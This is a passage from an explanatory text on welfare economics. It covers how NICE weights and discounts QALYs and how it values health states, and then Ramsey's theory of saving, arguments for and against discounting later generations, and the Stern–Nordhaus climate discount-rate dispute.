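Full health is 1 and death is 0 for everyone. This makes the scales comparable by convention, since a healthy year counts the same for a contented person as for a miserable one. Unlike with the robot's chores, the zero point also matters here, because treatments change how long people live. An extra year at 0.2 raises the total, but a drug that only prolonged life at −0.2 would lower it and so score worse than no treatment.

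### Severity and other weights

In NICE's standard analysis, a QALY has the same weight whoever receives it. The main exception is for severe disease, where NICE's committees can multiply the QALYs gained by 1.2 or 1.7. Wailoo (2024), in *A guide to calculating burden of illness for NICE Evaluations*, explains that severity depends on how many QALYs patients can expect over the rest of their lives under current care, compared with other people of the same age and sex. The absolute shortfall is the number of QALYs lost, and the proportional shortfall is the share lost. The research organisation OHE gives the cut-offs:

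| Weight | Proportional shortfall | Absolute shortfall (QALYs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 0.85 | Less than 12 |
| 1.2 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 12 to 18 |
| 1.7 | At least 0.95 | At least 18 |

If the two measures give different weights, the higher one applies. Suppose a man of 75 could expect 7 QALYs without his disease and 0.3 with it. He loses 6.7 QALYs, which is 96% of what he could have expected, so the weight is 1.7. A child whose disease reduces expected QALYs from 25 to 6 loses 76%, which is below the proportional cut-off, but the absolute loss of 19 also gives a weight of 1.7. At this weight, NICE's usual limit rises to between £42,500 and £59,500 for each unweighted QALY.

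Like prioritarians, NICE gives extra weight to people who are badly off. However, its weights rise in steps, so a group that loses 11.9 QALYs may get no extra weight while a group that loses 12 gets 20% more. The weights also count only future health, so a person who has been ill since childhood gets no extra weight for the years already lost. In its September 2024 board papers, NICE noted evidence that society highly values benefits to severely ill people, but called for more research on how much extra weight the public would give them.

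A higher price limit has the same effect as a higher weight. For treatments of ultra-rare diseases, NICE can accept £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, because it is difficult to develop medicines for so few patients. If the NHS pays £100,000 for a QALY in one group but no more than £25,000 in another, it effectively gives the first group at least four times the weight. *NICE's new methods*, a critique written before the limits rose, argues that such exceptions have become normal. If the budget is fixed and £100,000 would have gained four QALYs elsewhere in the NHS, other patients lose four QALYs so that patients with the rare disease can gain one.

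### A vaccine for children and a drug for the dying

NICE discounts both costs and health at 3.5% a year. A healthy year gained 30 years from now therefore counts as 1/1.035³⁰, or about 0.36 QALYs. At 1.5% it would count as about 0.64.

Suppose the NHS can spend £1 million on a vaccine for children, which gains 100 healthy years that all fall 30 years from now, or on a drug for dying patients, which gains 50 QALYs within the next few months. (In practice, a separate committee advises the UK government on vaccines, but the arithmetic is the same.) The discounted totals are:

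| Discount rate | Vaccine | Drug | Drug with a weight of 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 50 | 85 |
| 1.5% | 64 | 50 | 85 |
| 3.5% | 36 | 50 | 85 |

With equal weights, the vaccine ranks higher than the drug at any discount rate below about 2.3%. If the drug qualifies for the 1.7 severity multiplier, the vaccine ranks higher only below about 0.5%. Someone who wants the NHS to do more for today's children could therefore argue for a lower discount rate or a lower severity weight.

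NICE's committees may consider the 1.5% discount rate only if a treatment meets three conditions. It must be for people who would otherwise die or have a very severely impaired life, it must be likely to restore them to full or nearly full health, and the benefits must be likely to last for a very long time. A cure for a baby with a fatal genetic disease could qualify. A vaccine is less likely to qualify, because most of the children who receive it would never have become seriously ill.

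NICE took its 3.5% discount rate from the Treasury, as its *Discounting of health benefits in special circumstances* (2011) explains. Part of the Treasury's rate reflects rising incomes, since an extra pound is worth less to people as they get richer. It is much less obvious that an extra year of health also becomes less valuable.

The usual argument for discounting health at the same rate as costs is that different rates can make it look best to wait forever. Suppose a programme costs £20,000 and gains one QALY, and a planner discounts costs at 3.5% but health at 0%. If the programme starts a year later, its cost in today's terms falls to £19,324, but the QALY still counts as 1. Waiting another year looks better still, so the planner never starts. Those who favour a lower rate for health can reply that NICE's committees usually decide whether to fund a treatment, not when. The problem also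 disappears if the amount society will pay for a QALY rises fast enough over time.

### One value for different patients

Two patients can give the same five answers on the questionnaire and be affected very differently. Suppose severe difficulty walking has a utility of 0.5 for a keen hiker and 0.9 for someone who spends most of her time reading. If the value set assigns it 0.7, a cure is counted as a gain of 0.3 QALYs a year for each of them, although the true gain is 0.5 for the hiker and 0.1 for the reader.

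If NICE makes one decision for both patients, it can use the average, because the total gain is 0.6 either way. The average is a problem when the NHS could treat the two patients differently. If the cure costs £10,000 a year, its cost based on the average is about £33,000 per QALY for each patient. The true cost is £20,000 per QALY for the hiker and £100,000 for the reader, so the NHS would do more good by offering the cure only to people like the hiker.

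Using the average also assumes that patients would, on average, value their states as the public does. However, people who live with a condition tend to rate it higher than people who only imagine it. A woman who loses the use of her legs may change her job, learn new skills and find new things to enjoy. A healthy person imagining her life is likely to focus on the loss and overlook these changes.

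Suppose the public gives her state a utility of 0.5 and patients give it 0.8. Before discounting, a treatment that works for ten years gains:

| Treatment | Using the public's value | Using the patients' value |
|---|---|---|
| Restores full health | 5 QALYs | 2 QALYs |
| Prolongs life in the same state | 5 QALYs | 8 QALYs |

Using patients' values would thus strengthen the case for keeping these patients alive but weaken the case for curing them.

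Defenders of the public's values point out that the public pays for the NHS and that anyone may need it. On this view, the value set is like an insurance policy that people choose before they know which illnesses they will get. Defenders also argue that some patients adapt by lowering their expectations. A man who has given up hope of travelling may say that he is content, even though he has lost something important. Critics reply that patients know what their lives are like, and that the public's preferences may rest on wrong predictions about living with an illness.

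Both sides have a point, because a high rating could mean either that a person's life has improved or that they expect less from it. NICE's method captures some of the improvement. If the woman finds a new job that she can do well, she can report fewer problems with her usual activities, and her utility rises. The method misses changes that don't affect her answers, such as a new interest that makes the same level of disability easier to live with.

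### Different methods, different utilities

A person's answers also depend on the method. In the standard gamble, which uses the same idea as von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities, the interviewer offers Dana a treatment that either restores full health or kills her immediately. If she is indifferent between staying in severe pain and taking the treatment with an 85% chance of full health, the utility of severe pain is 0.85. Time trade-off gave only 0.7 for the same state. The gamble may give a higher number because she dislikes risking her life.

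A drug that removes the pain for £6,000 a year would cost £20,000 per QALY using time trade-off and £40,000 using the standard gamble. Only the first is within NICE's usual limit. NICE accepts that different methods produce different utilities and prefers the EQ-5D for all adults for consistency. This makes comparisons between drugs fairer, but it doesn't show which method is right.

Time trade-off also mixes utility with time preference. Suppose Dana discounts her own future at 3.5% a year. She values the last three years of a ten-year life less than the earlier ones, so she gives them up more readily. If she is indifferent between ten years in pain and seven healthy years, the true utility of living in pain is (1 − γ⁷)/(1 − γ¹⁰), which is about 0.735 at γ = 1/1.035. The standard calculation gives 0.7. When NICE then discounts her QALYs, her time preference affects the sum twice, through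 both u and γ.

Changes in the value set have had large effects too. The set that NICE used until 2026 came from interviews in the early 1990s. Its worst state had a value of −0.594, and over a third of states were valued as worse than death. In *Valuing health-related quality of life* (2018), Devlin, Shah, Feng and colleagues used newer interviews to produce a set for England. Its worst state had a value of −0.285, and only 5.1% of states were valued as worse than death. NICE decided not to use it after independent reviewers raised concerns about the data and the modelling. The worst state in the set by Rowen and colleagues has a value close to the old −0.594.

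Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, reports that NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new set. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) describes a test on 39 past decisions. The median changes were:

| Type of medicine | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | +14% | −12% |
| Other conditions, extends life | +10% | −9% |
| Other conditions, does not extend life | −37% | +59% |

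The pattern is similar to the one for patients' values. Total QALYs rose in every appraisal, both with and without the new medicine. When a year of illness has a higher utility, an extra year of life is worth more, but there is less room to improve the years a patient already has. If a drug gains 37% fewer QALYs at the same price, its cost per QALY rises by about 59%, for example from £25,000 to about £39,700, which is above NICE's usual limit.

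The 59% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 11 results, for conditions such as migraine, psoriasis and ulcerative colitis. NICE says most of these drugs had very small gains, so even a modest price cut could offset much of the increase, and it doesn't expect a large effect on access. Lamb, who writes for the drug industry's trade body, the ABPI, is more worried that patients could lose access to some medicines. He reports that the ABPI's test on 71 appraisals also found that effects varied by type of treatment. The ABPI has a commercial interest in higher estimates of benefit, but its results support NICE's on the direction of the changes.

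NICE has good reasons to prefer the new value set because its data are recent and the methods have improved. But the median gain from treatment fell by more than a third between the two calculations, even though nothing about migraine or psoriasis had changed.

### The disability objection

Suppose two patients will die without a treatment and live ten more years with it. One will be in full health, and the other uses a wheelchair and has a utility of 0.6. Before discounting, the treatment gains 10 QALYs for the first patient and 6 for the second. If the NHS can treat only one of them, maximising total QALYs means treating the first, even though the second may want to go on living just as much. The philosopher John Harris called this "double jeopardy", because the second patient already has a disability and then also has a weaker claim to be saved.

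One reply is that NICE assesses treatments for groups and doesn't choose between individual patients. This makes the objection less direct but doesn't remove it. A drug that prolongs the lives of people with a disabling condition still produces 6 QALYs per patient instead of 10, so NICE will pay less for it.

Defenders also argue that ignoring quality of life would harm disabled people. If the second patient's utility were set at 1, saving her life would count as 10 QALYs, but a treatment that enabled her to walk again would count as nothing. A higher welfare weight can't solve the problem either. With a weight of 10/6, her ten years in a wheelchair would count as 10. But a treatment that saved her life and restored her to full health would count as 16.7, while saving the other patient, who would also be in full health, would count as only 10.

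Another proposal is to count every added year of life as 1 and use quality of life only to value improvements in years that patients would have lived anyway. This treats the two patients equally when their lives are at stake. But suppose one drug gives the second patient ten more years at a quality of 0.6 and another gives her ten more years at 0.9. Both drugs would get the same score even though she prefers the second and nobody else is affected, which violates strict Pareto.

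NICE's severity weights partly address this problem. If the second patient's life-threatening illness qualifies for the 1.7 multiplier, her 6 QALYs count as 10.2. But the same illness may qualify in the first patient too, and then the gap between them remains.

Critics also object to the figure of 0.6 because it comes mostly from people who have never lived with the disability. Patients' own ratings might be higher. If so, using them would narrow the gap between the value assigned to saving the life of someone with the disability and someone without it. As with adaptation, it would also reduce the measured benefit of treating the disability.

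The 2026 change of value set had mixed effects of this kind. NICE's review found that people with multiple sclerosis, Duchenne muscular dystrophy or ulcerative colitis could lose out, because some of their treatments might become less cost-effective. All three conditions can count as disabilities under the Equality Act. Cancer does too, but people with cancer are likely to benefit. NICE plans to tell its committees which groups are at risk and remind them that they can accept other measures when there is evidence that the EQ-5D is unsuitable for a condition.

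### Manski's critique

QALYs are one example of a wider problem that the economist Charles Manski describes. To rank policies, economists need a welfare function, a rule that turns people's situations into a measure of how well society is doing, but society doesn't supply one. *What is the General Welfare?* (Manski, 2025) argues that economists choose functions through a mixture of guesses about social values, evidence about preferences and mathematical convenience. Some choose a function because it justifies a policy they already favour.

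Manski's example of convenience is the theory of income tax that James Mirrlees introduced in 1971. It usually assumes that everyone has the same preferences between consumption and leisure and that people differ only in how much they can earn. Mirrlees acknowledged that the best tax schedule was sensitive to the preferences he assumed. But economists still can't predict from theory whether a higher tax makes people work more or less, and Manski thinks the evidence on preferences is too weak to settle which tax policy is best.

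Cost-benefit analysis often adds up what each person would pay for a policy, without openly choosing welfare weights. This gives richer people's interests more weight because they can pay more. For instance, it could justify moving police from a poor neighbourhood to a rich one. QALYs avoid this bias because a year of full health counts the same for rich and poor patients.

Manski admires the attempt to measure health preferences and considers NICE a remarkable case of a real planner using survey data to make utilitarian decisions on a large scale. But he thinks the QALY rests on questionable assumptions made for simplicity, and that answers to questions about imaginary choices are hard to interpret. He also criticises economists for assuming that people care only about their own situation. Dana might accept slightly worse health so that severely ill patients could be treated first, but a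 time trade-off interview covers only her own life.

To guard against choosing a value set for its results, Rowen and colleagues selected their model using criteria they had set in advance, and an independent team checked the data and modelling. The other numbers in NICE's sum have less evidence behind them. The increase in the price limit followed a government decision and came with a trade deal. The severity weights replaced an earlier rule for treatments at the end of life, and NICE's 2024 review checked whether they had left other patients any worse off than that rule did. This is a sensible test for a fixed budget, but it can't show whether a severely ill patient's QALY should count 1.7 times as much as anyone else's.

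## Saving for later generations and whether they may count for less

In the 1920s Frank Ramsey, a mathematician and philosopher at Cambridge, asked how much of its income a nation should save. Savings pay for factories, railways and schools, which make later people richer. Most of the people who benefit are not the ones who went without, so the answer depends on how much the utility of later generations (their well-being, or what Ramsey called enjoyment) should count.

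### Ramsey's model

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, imagined a community that lasts forever, with constant population and tastes. He assumed that enjoyments at different times can be added together, that inventions come only from growing wealth, and that no war, earthquake or selfish later generation uses up the savings. He left aside how people share income at any one time. He refused to discount later enjoyments, calling discounting "ethically indefensible" and blaming it on "the weakness of the imagination".

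Without discounting, the total enjoyment of an endless future can be infinite whatever the community does. Ramsey therefore assumed that there is a highest level of enjoyment that the community can reach or approach, which he called Bliss. He then looked for the plan with the smallest total shortfall from Bliss, and found that it follows a simple rule:

yearly saving × marginal utility = Bliss − present utility

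Marginal utility is the utility of spending one more pound. The economist John Maynard Keynes showed Ramsey a short argument for the rule. Suppose the community saves £100 a year. If it saves £1 less this year, it needs about 1.01 years to save what it would have saved in one, so everything afterwards happens a hundredth of a year late. The community therefore has its present utility instead of Bliss for an extra hundredth of a year, and loses a hundredth of the gap between them. At the best rate of saving, this loss equals the marginal utility of the pound. Multiplying both by 100 gives the rule.

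Ramsey illustrated the rule with made-up figures for a family:

| Yearly spending | Utility |
|---|---|
| £150 | 2 |
| £200 | 3 |
| £300 | 4 |
| £500 | 5 |
| £1,000 | 6 |
| £2,000 | 7 |
| £5,000 | 8 (Bliss) |

A family with an income of £500 should save about £300 and live on £200. Its utility is then 3, which is 5 short of Bliss. Ramsey fitted a curve to the first three rows and estimated that one more pound of spending would add 1/60 of a unit at this level. Since 300 × 1/60 = 5, which equals the shortfall, the rule holds. If the family spent £300 and saved £200, an extra pound of spending would add only about 1/300 of a unit, and 200 × 1/300 is about 0.67. That is far below the shortfall of 4, so the family should save more.

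So the family saves 60% of its income. Ramsey accepted that this was much more than anyone would normally suggest. He also found it paradoxical that the interest rate doesn't appear in the rule, so the family should save the same £300 whether its savings earn 1% or 5%.

He thought some of what he had left out would change the answer. A growing population is a reason to save more. Inventions could work either way, because they create new things worth saving for but also make later income easier to earn. He thought the most serious omission was the chance that wars and earthquakes would destroy what people had saved.

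### Giving up 100 units now

A simpler case shows how much depends on the discount factor γ. Suppose each generation lives for one period, and the present generation can give up 100 units of utility so that every later generation gains 1 unit, forever. The discounted gain is γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which equals γ/(1−γ). The sacrifice raises the double sum only if this gain is more than 100, so γ must be above 100/101, or about 0.990.

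That γ applies to a whole generation. If a generation lasts 30 years, the yearly rates work out as follows:

| δ per year | γ per generation | Largest sacrifice worth making |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.997 | 333 |
| 0.1% | 0.970 | 33 |
| 1.5% | 0.640 | 1.8 |
| 3.5% | 0.356 | 0.55 |

At a discount rate of 1.5% a year, the present generation should give up no more than 1.8 units to make every later generation better off by 1 unit, which seems too little. But if γ is 1, there is no limit. In an endless future, the present generation should even give up a million units so that each later generation gains a thousandth of a unit, because the total gain exceeds the loss after a billion generations.

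Ramsey's family doesn't have to give up everything, because each further pound it saves takes away more utility than the last and because utility can't rise above Bliss. Many economists still think saving 60% would be too demanding, and see this as a reason to make δ positive.

### The case against pure time preference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wrote that, from an impartial point of view, a person's happiness is worth the same whenever that person lives. Sidgwick made one exception, because we are less certain how our actions will affect later people, or whether those people will exist. This uncertainty is a reason to discount for risk, but not to give less weight to happiness that does occur.

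Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, illustrates the same idea with a headache. If the patient and her circumstances are the same, it is hard to see why curing the headache should be worth less in one year than in another. Derek Parfit compared discounting by date with discounting by distance. A planner who counted an injury for 1% less with every mile between the victim and London would have to explain why the miles mattered. Distance often goes together with things that do matter, such as how much we know about a place or what we have promised the people there. Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen argued that we should account for such things directly, for dates as well as for places.

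Cowen also argued that a positive δ conflicts with the Pareto condition. Suppose Sarah could grow from a frozen embryo either now or in a hundred years. Her lifetime well-being would be 50 if she lived now and 55 if she lived later, and nobody else would be affected, so the Pareto condition favours the later life. But at δ = 1.5%, the later life counts as only about 12, so a planner who maximises W would choose the life that is worse for her.

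If the same discounting is extended backwards in time, a death in 1926 was as bad as 4.4 deaths today, which is absurd. A planner could avoid this by discounting only the future, but then planners at different dates will disagree. Suppose γ is 0.64 per generation, and we can give up 1 unit so that the next generation gains 1.5. We refuse, because 1.5 × 0.64 is only 0.96. The next generation counts past and present utility equally, so it will wish that we had accepted. We can foresee this disagreement now, and it doesn't depend on anyone learning anything new. The philosopher John Broome considers this kind of incoherence in policy irrational.

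The argument from disagreement is weaker than the others. It would be odd for one person to plan for a regret she could foresee and avoid, but here the planners are different people. The arguments from headaches and distance show that happiness isn't less valuable because of its date, but a person can accept this and still think she may care more about some people than about others.

### Excessive sacrifice

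The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that impartiality between generations would require too much of the present one. Greaves reports Arrow's calculation that, under plausible-looking assumptions, a planner with δ = 0 would have us save over two thirds of our income.

A simple version of Ramsey's model shows how such large figures arise. Suppose a nation earns a return μ on all its capital, and let σ measure how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. At σ = 1, a pound is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and at σ = 3 it is worth an eighth as much. On the best plan, consumption grows at (μ − δ)/σ a year, because a higher return favours waiting while impatience and later wealth favour spending now. If the nation saves a share s of its output, its capital grows at sμ. Capital and consumption have to grow at the same rate, since otherwise the nation would either run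 out of capital or pile up more than it ever used. The best share is therefore

s = (μ − δ)/(σμ)

If δ = 0, this is 1/σ, and the return drops out, as it did in Ramsey's rule. With a return of 5%, the shares are:

| δ per year | σ | Share of output saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 98% |
| 3% | 1 | 40% |
| 0 | 1.5 | 67% |
| 1.5% | 1.5 | 47% |
| 0 | 3 | 33% |

Climate economists have used the values in the first three rows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the 98% saving rate "outlandish", especially because the rate is the same however poor the nation is at the start. China and a few other countries have saved 40% to 45%. The comparison is rough, because capital in this model includes education and health, so some spending that national accounts record as consumption would count as saving. Technical progress, which the model leaves out, would also lower the figure, but neither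 point makes 98% look reasonable.

Critics of utilitarianism often object that it would make rich people give away most of their money. Greaves points out that the objection is stronger for saving, because the people who sacrifice are usually poorer than the people who benefit. A pound invested at 5% grows to more than £11 in fifty years. If people are then five times as rich and σ is 1, each of those pounds does a fifth as much good as a pound today. The investment still does more than twice as much good as spending the pound now, so a planner with δ = 0 takes it from the poorer generation.

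One reply is to choose a higher σ. Greaves cites several economists who conclude that marginal utility must fall faster than Arrow assumed, not that δ must be positive. Raising σ from 1.5 to 3 cuts the saving share from 67% to 33% without any discounting. But σ also affects how a planner compares people who are alive at the same time. At σ = 3, a pound is worth eight times as much to someone with half the income, so a planner who uses this value to let present people save less for their richer descendants should also favour a great deal of redistribution from rich to poor today. Some people will welcome this strong view about equality, but it needs its own defence.

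Parfit and Cowen reply that Arrow's objection concerns what morality requires of us, not how good outcomes are. One can hold that later well-being is as valuable as ours and still deny that we have to maximise the total. On this view, we should limit sacrifice with a rule, such as that no generation has to save more than a quarter of its income, rather than by discounting later well-being.

At σ = 1.5, raising the discount rate δ from 0 to 1.5% reduces the saving share from 67% to 47%, which is still higher than almost any country saves. At a rate of 1.5%, one unit of utility now counts for as much as about 1,710 units in 500 years. So a planner who uses δ to limit the present generation's sacrifice reduces it only modestly, and almost ignores people in the distant future, even when helping them would take very little sacrifice. A cap on saving can limit the sacrifice to any chosen level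 while weighting every generation's utility equally. But somebody has to choose the cap, and a generation could refuse to go slightly over it even to prevent a disaster.

In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls offered a more principled limit by asking what people would agree to if they didn't know which generation they belonged to. Since nobody can make earlier generations save, purely selfish people might agree to save nothing. Rawls therefore required them to choose a principle they would want earlier generations to have followed too. He thought they would ask little of poor generations and more of richer ones, and that the duty to keep adding to the nation's capital would end once just institutions were secure. Under the formula, by contrast, a poor nation saves the same share as a rich one.

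Rawls rejected pure time preference as firmly as Ramsey did. He accepted that a utilitarian could use it to avoid extreme sacrifices, but thought that needing this correction suggested the theory's starting point was wrong.

Koopmans thought it foolish to treat any ethical principle as sacred before seeing what it implied in a range of possible economies. He proposed trying different values of δ, looking at how each generation fares, and only then choosing one. This is sensible, but it doesn't always favour discounting. In a model where production depends on a resource that runs out, such as oil, Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal showed that any positive δ makes consumption fall towards zero in the long run. Robert Solow found that consumption could keep rising in a similar model without discounting. Anyone who rejects δ = 0 because it asks too much of the present should be at least as worried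 about a rate that leaves later people with almost nothing.

### Partiality towards nearer generations

Arrow, among others, also defended a positive δ as a permissible partiality, like a parent's towards her own child. Mogensen develops this idea most fully in *The only ethical argument for positive δ*. The title comes from the economist Nicholas Stern, who found no other ethical argument for a positive δ convincing. The next generation consists of our children, nephews and nieces, the one after that of our grandchildren, and so on. Our family ties get weaker with each generation, so the extra weight we may give to our relatives should fall too. Mogensen calls this discounting for kinship.

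Mogensen's position avoids a common argument for impartiality. The philosopher Simon Caney says a person's place in time can't give them a lower moral status. Mogensen agrees, but notes that he cares more about his wife than about anyone else without thinking others have a lower status. He has a reason to favour her that other people don't share.

Economists may discount for reasons of this kind. Mogensen credits the philosopher Paul Kelleher with pointing out that economists adopted the mathematics of Ramsey's theory but not necessarily his utilitarianism. An economist can use W to work out what a particular society should do, given its own loyalties, without claiming that W measures how good outcomes are from everyone's point of view. If economists are using W this way, the headache argument doesn't count against their discounting. Greaves describes the critics' reply that an impartial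 measure of value plus a separate permission to favour one's own would express this view better than a single discounted sum.

One of Parfit's two objections to using kinship to justify a standard discount rate was that special relationships make no difference to how wrong it is to inflict grave harm. A factory owner may buy presents for his children and not for strangers, but he may not poison a stranger's well to pay for them. Mogensen replies that many people think you may divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one, but the reasons against this would be much stronger if the one were your own child. This shows that kinship can strengthen the duty not to kill. But it doesn't show that our duty not to kill strangers is weak, and that is the duty that protects people born in 500 years.

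Parfit's other objection is more damaging. We owe some concern to every stranger, and kinship only adds to it. As the ties weaken, the weight on our descendants should fall towards the weight on a stranger alive today and then stop falling. A constant δ makes it keep falling towards zero. Suppose a stranger's utility has a weight of 1 and our own generation's has a weight of 5:

| Generation | Extra weight halves each time | Constant γ of 0.6 |
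|---|---|---|
| Our own | 5 | 5 |
| Children | 3 | 3 |
| Grandchildren | 2 | 1.8 |
| Great-grandchildren | 1.5 | 1.08 |
| Great-great-grandchildren | 1.25 | 0.65 |
| Ten generations from now | 1.004 | 0.03 |

The two columns are close for the first few generations, but with a constant γ, our great-great-grandchildren already count for less than strangers. Mogensen accepts this and concludes that a constant rate is wrong. At 1.5% a year, someone who would rather give 1 unit to a living relative than 1,709 units to descendants in 500 years should be just as willing to put that relative ahead of 1,709 living strangers. He thinks this would take "an excessive degree of clan loyalty".

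This also means that partiality can't prevent excessive sacrifice. In the earlier example, the present generation can give up 100 units so that every later generation gains 1. With the weights in the middle column, the loss counts as 5 × 100 = 500. The gains count as 3, 2, 1.5, 1.25 and so on, never falling below 1. Their total passes 500 after 497 generations and keeps growing. If the future is endless, the present generation should therefore make the sacrifice, even though it counts itself five times as heavily as a stranger.

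A weight that levels off also makes plans unstable. Suppose our children could give up 1 unit each so that our grandchildren gain 1.6. We give our children a weight of 3 and our grandchildren 2, so we think this is worth doing, since 2 × 1.6 = 3.2 is more than 3. But our children will give themselves a weight of 5 and their own children 3, and 3 × 1.6 = 4.8 is less than 5, so they will refuse. When Ramsey studied discounting in 1928, he used a constant rate because any other would lead successive generations with the same kind of preferences to disagree about the same choice.

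Mogensen doesn't think this makes anyone irrational. Two people can hold opposite beliefs without either being inconsistent, and later generations likewise have different people to be loyal to. This is a good answer to the charge of irrationality, but we still can't rely on our children to pass on what we save for our grandchildren.

Partiality justifies giving less weight to our own distant descendants than to closer ones, but it doesn't justify giving less weight to future strangers than to present ones. A Swede with no relatives in Bangladesh has no reason of kinship to prefer helping Bangladeshis today over helping Bangladeshis in a century. Rich countries face a similar choice when they decide whether to spend money on development aid or on cutting emissions. Kinship also differs from person to person, so it doesn't give a single δ for everyone.

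Mogensen thinks that these limits largely disappear if the world as a whole makes the decision. Suppose two mothers each have a child who is drowning, an unrelated girl is drowning too, and the mothers can save exactly two of the three by working together. Neither mother has a reason to prefer saving the other mother's child to saving the unrelated girl, yet together they have most reason to save their own two children. In the same way, everyone alive today may together have a reason to favour the next generation, since all its members are their children.

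The example is persuasive for the two mothers, who work together and each have a child at risk. It is less clear that everyone alive forms a group that can have reasons of its own, and Mogensen leaves open whether its members would be individuals or states. Even if the argument works, it supports only the weights that the present generation may use when it acts for itself. These weights are one row of the earlier matrix w_ij, and later generations would have different rows. Someone who wants to know which outcome is best, and not just which one we may choose, still has no reason to make δ positive.

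### Respecting the preferences people have

People borrow at interest, save less than they could and generally prefer to have good things soon. *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost Benefit Analysis* (Robinson 1990) describes a defence of discounting on democratic grounds, which holds that a government must respect these preferences. In the version Greaves discusses, interest rates on credit markets show how much people are willing to give up now for more later, and a democratic government should discount the future at the same rate.

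However, an interest rate applies to money, so it doesn't measure how much people discount utility. Different people also discount at different rates, so the government would have to decide whose rate to use. In one version of Ramsey's model, families live forever and differ only in their discount rates. Families whose discount rate is below the interest rate keep saving until they reach Bliss, and those with higher rates end up at subsistence level. A government that respected each family's preferences would have to accept this result.

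Most of these preferences also concern people's own lives. If Dana would rather have a holiday this year than a slightly better one next year, a government has some reason to let her choose, but it can't infer from her impatience how to treat somebody else's holidays. A planner can respect such preferences without giving later people less weight if it discounts each person's utility from their own birth. At δ = 3%, a person's utility at 60 would count about 41% as much as the same utility at 30, whether she was born in 2000 or in 2100.

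Ramsey may have discounted the future when speaking for himself but not when speaking for a nation. In 1925 he told a Cambridge discussion society that the world would eventually cool and everything would die, but that "its present value at compound interest is almost nothing". Three years later, in a journal article, he called such discounting indefensible. Dasgupta (2023), in *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, considers whether Ramsey had changed his mind or had just presented a more respectable view for the journal. He prefers the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's suggestion that the talk expressed Ramsey's personal discount rate and the article a public one.

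Some people do care less about later generations simply because they come later, and would vote that way. The democratic argument is strongest here, because these preferences concern the policy itself. But later generations will have preferences too, and they can't vote or lend money today. Suppose each of two generations counts the other's utility at 0.64 of its own. A government that respects only the present generation's preferences gives the later one a weight of 0.64. If it gives both generations' preferences equal weight, each generation's utility gets a total weight of 1 + 0.64 = 1.64, and the discounting disappears.

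## Discount rates in climate policy

Cutting emissions costs money now and prevents damage that mostly happens decades or centuries later. How much a government should spend on cuts therefore depends heavily on how it discounts the future. In 2006 the *Stern review on the economics of climate change*, which Nicholas Stern led for the British government, concluded that the benefits of strong and early action far outweigh the costs of not acting. The American economist William Nordhaus thought countries should start with modest cuts and increase them gradually. Greaves traces the disagreement almost entirely to their discount rates, which she gives as 1.4% a year for Stern and 5% for Nordhaus.

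These are consumption discount rates, r. Each includes some pure time preference, δ, but most of each rate comes from expecting later people to be richer.

### The Ramsey rule

Suppose a government can take $1 from people this year and return it with interest next year. The discount rate r is the interest rate at which doing so leaves the double sum unchanged.

Next year's dollar counts for less for two reasons. The government discounts next year's utility at the rate δ. And if people are richer next year, an extra dollar adds less to their utility. How much less depends on g, the yearly growth in average consumption, and on η (eta), which is the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when consumption rises by 1%. (This is the same quantity as σ in the formula for saving.) If consumption grows by 2% and η is 2, an extra dollar loses about 4% of its value. The interest has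 to make up for both effects, which gives the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + ηg

To derive it, let u′(c) be the utility of an extra dollar at consumption level c. Giving up $1 now loses u′(c₀). Receiving 1 + r dollars next year adds γ(1 + r)u′(c₁). The two are equal when

1 + r = (1/γ) × u′(c₀)/u′(c₁)

The first factor, 1/γ, is 1 + δ. If η is constant, the second is (1 + g)^η, because each 1% of growth lowers the value of a dollar by about η%. So 1 + r = (1 + δ)(1 + g)^η, and for small rates r is close to δ + ηg. With δ = 1.5%, η = 2 and g = 2%, the exact rate is 5.6% and the sum is 5.5%.

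### Stern's and Nordhaus's numbers

Stern used δ = 0.1%, η = 1 and g = 1.3%. Nordhaus's model of that period has δ = 1.5% and η = 2, and growth starts at around 2%. (Greaves lists his δ as 1%, which is why her figure for r is 5%.) The table shows what $1 million of damage in 100 years is worth today at each rate, and what happens if Stern adopts some of Nordhaus's numbers:

| | δ | η | g | r | Value today |
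|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Stern with Nordhaus's δ | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | $63,000 |
| Stern with Nordhaus's η | 0.1% | 2 | 1.3% | 2.7% | $70,000 |
| Stern with Nordhaus's η and g | 0.1% | 2 | 2% | 4.1% | $18,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4,700 |

It is worth spending up to $249,000 today to prevent the damage at Stern's discount rate, but only about $5,000 at Nordhaus's.

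Only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates come from δ, and the other 2.7 come from ηg, although much of the debate was about whether δ should be close to zero. Someone who rejects pure time preference entirely but agrees with Nordhaus about growth and η would still get a rate of 4%.

Holding r fixed for a century simplifies both positions. Growth slows over time in Nordhaus's model, so r falls. The Stern Review simulated many possible futures with different growth rates, so r differed between them.

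The Review estimated that strong action would cost about 1% of world output a year, and doing nothing 5% or more. Nordhaus (2007) replied in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* that the Review's case for drastic immediate cuts depends decisively on combining a near-zero δ with its choice of utility function. He favoured what economists call a climate-policy ramp, in which countries first put most of their money into ordinary investments, which earn more, and cut emissions more sharply later, when they are richer and the damage is closer. Nordhaus still wanted some immediate action, so the dispute was about the size and timing of the cuts.

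### Inequality and risk

In the table, raising η makes climate damage count for less, which gives anyone who wants strong climate policy a reason to prefer a low η. But as with saving, a lower η also commits a planner to caring less about inequality between people alive at the same time.

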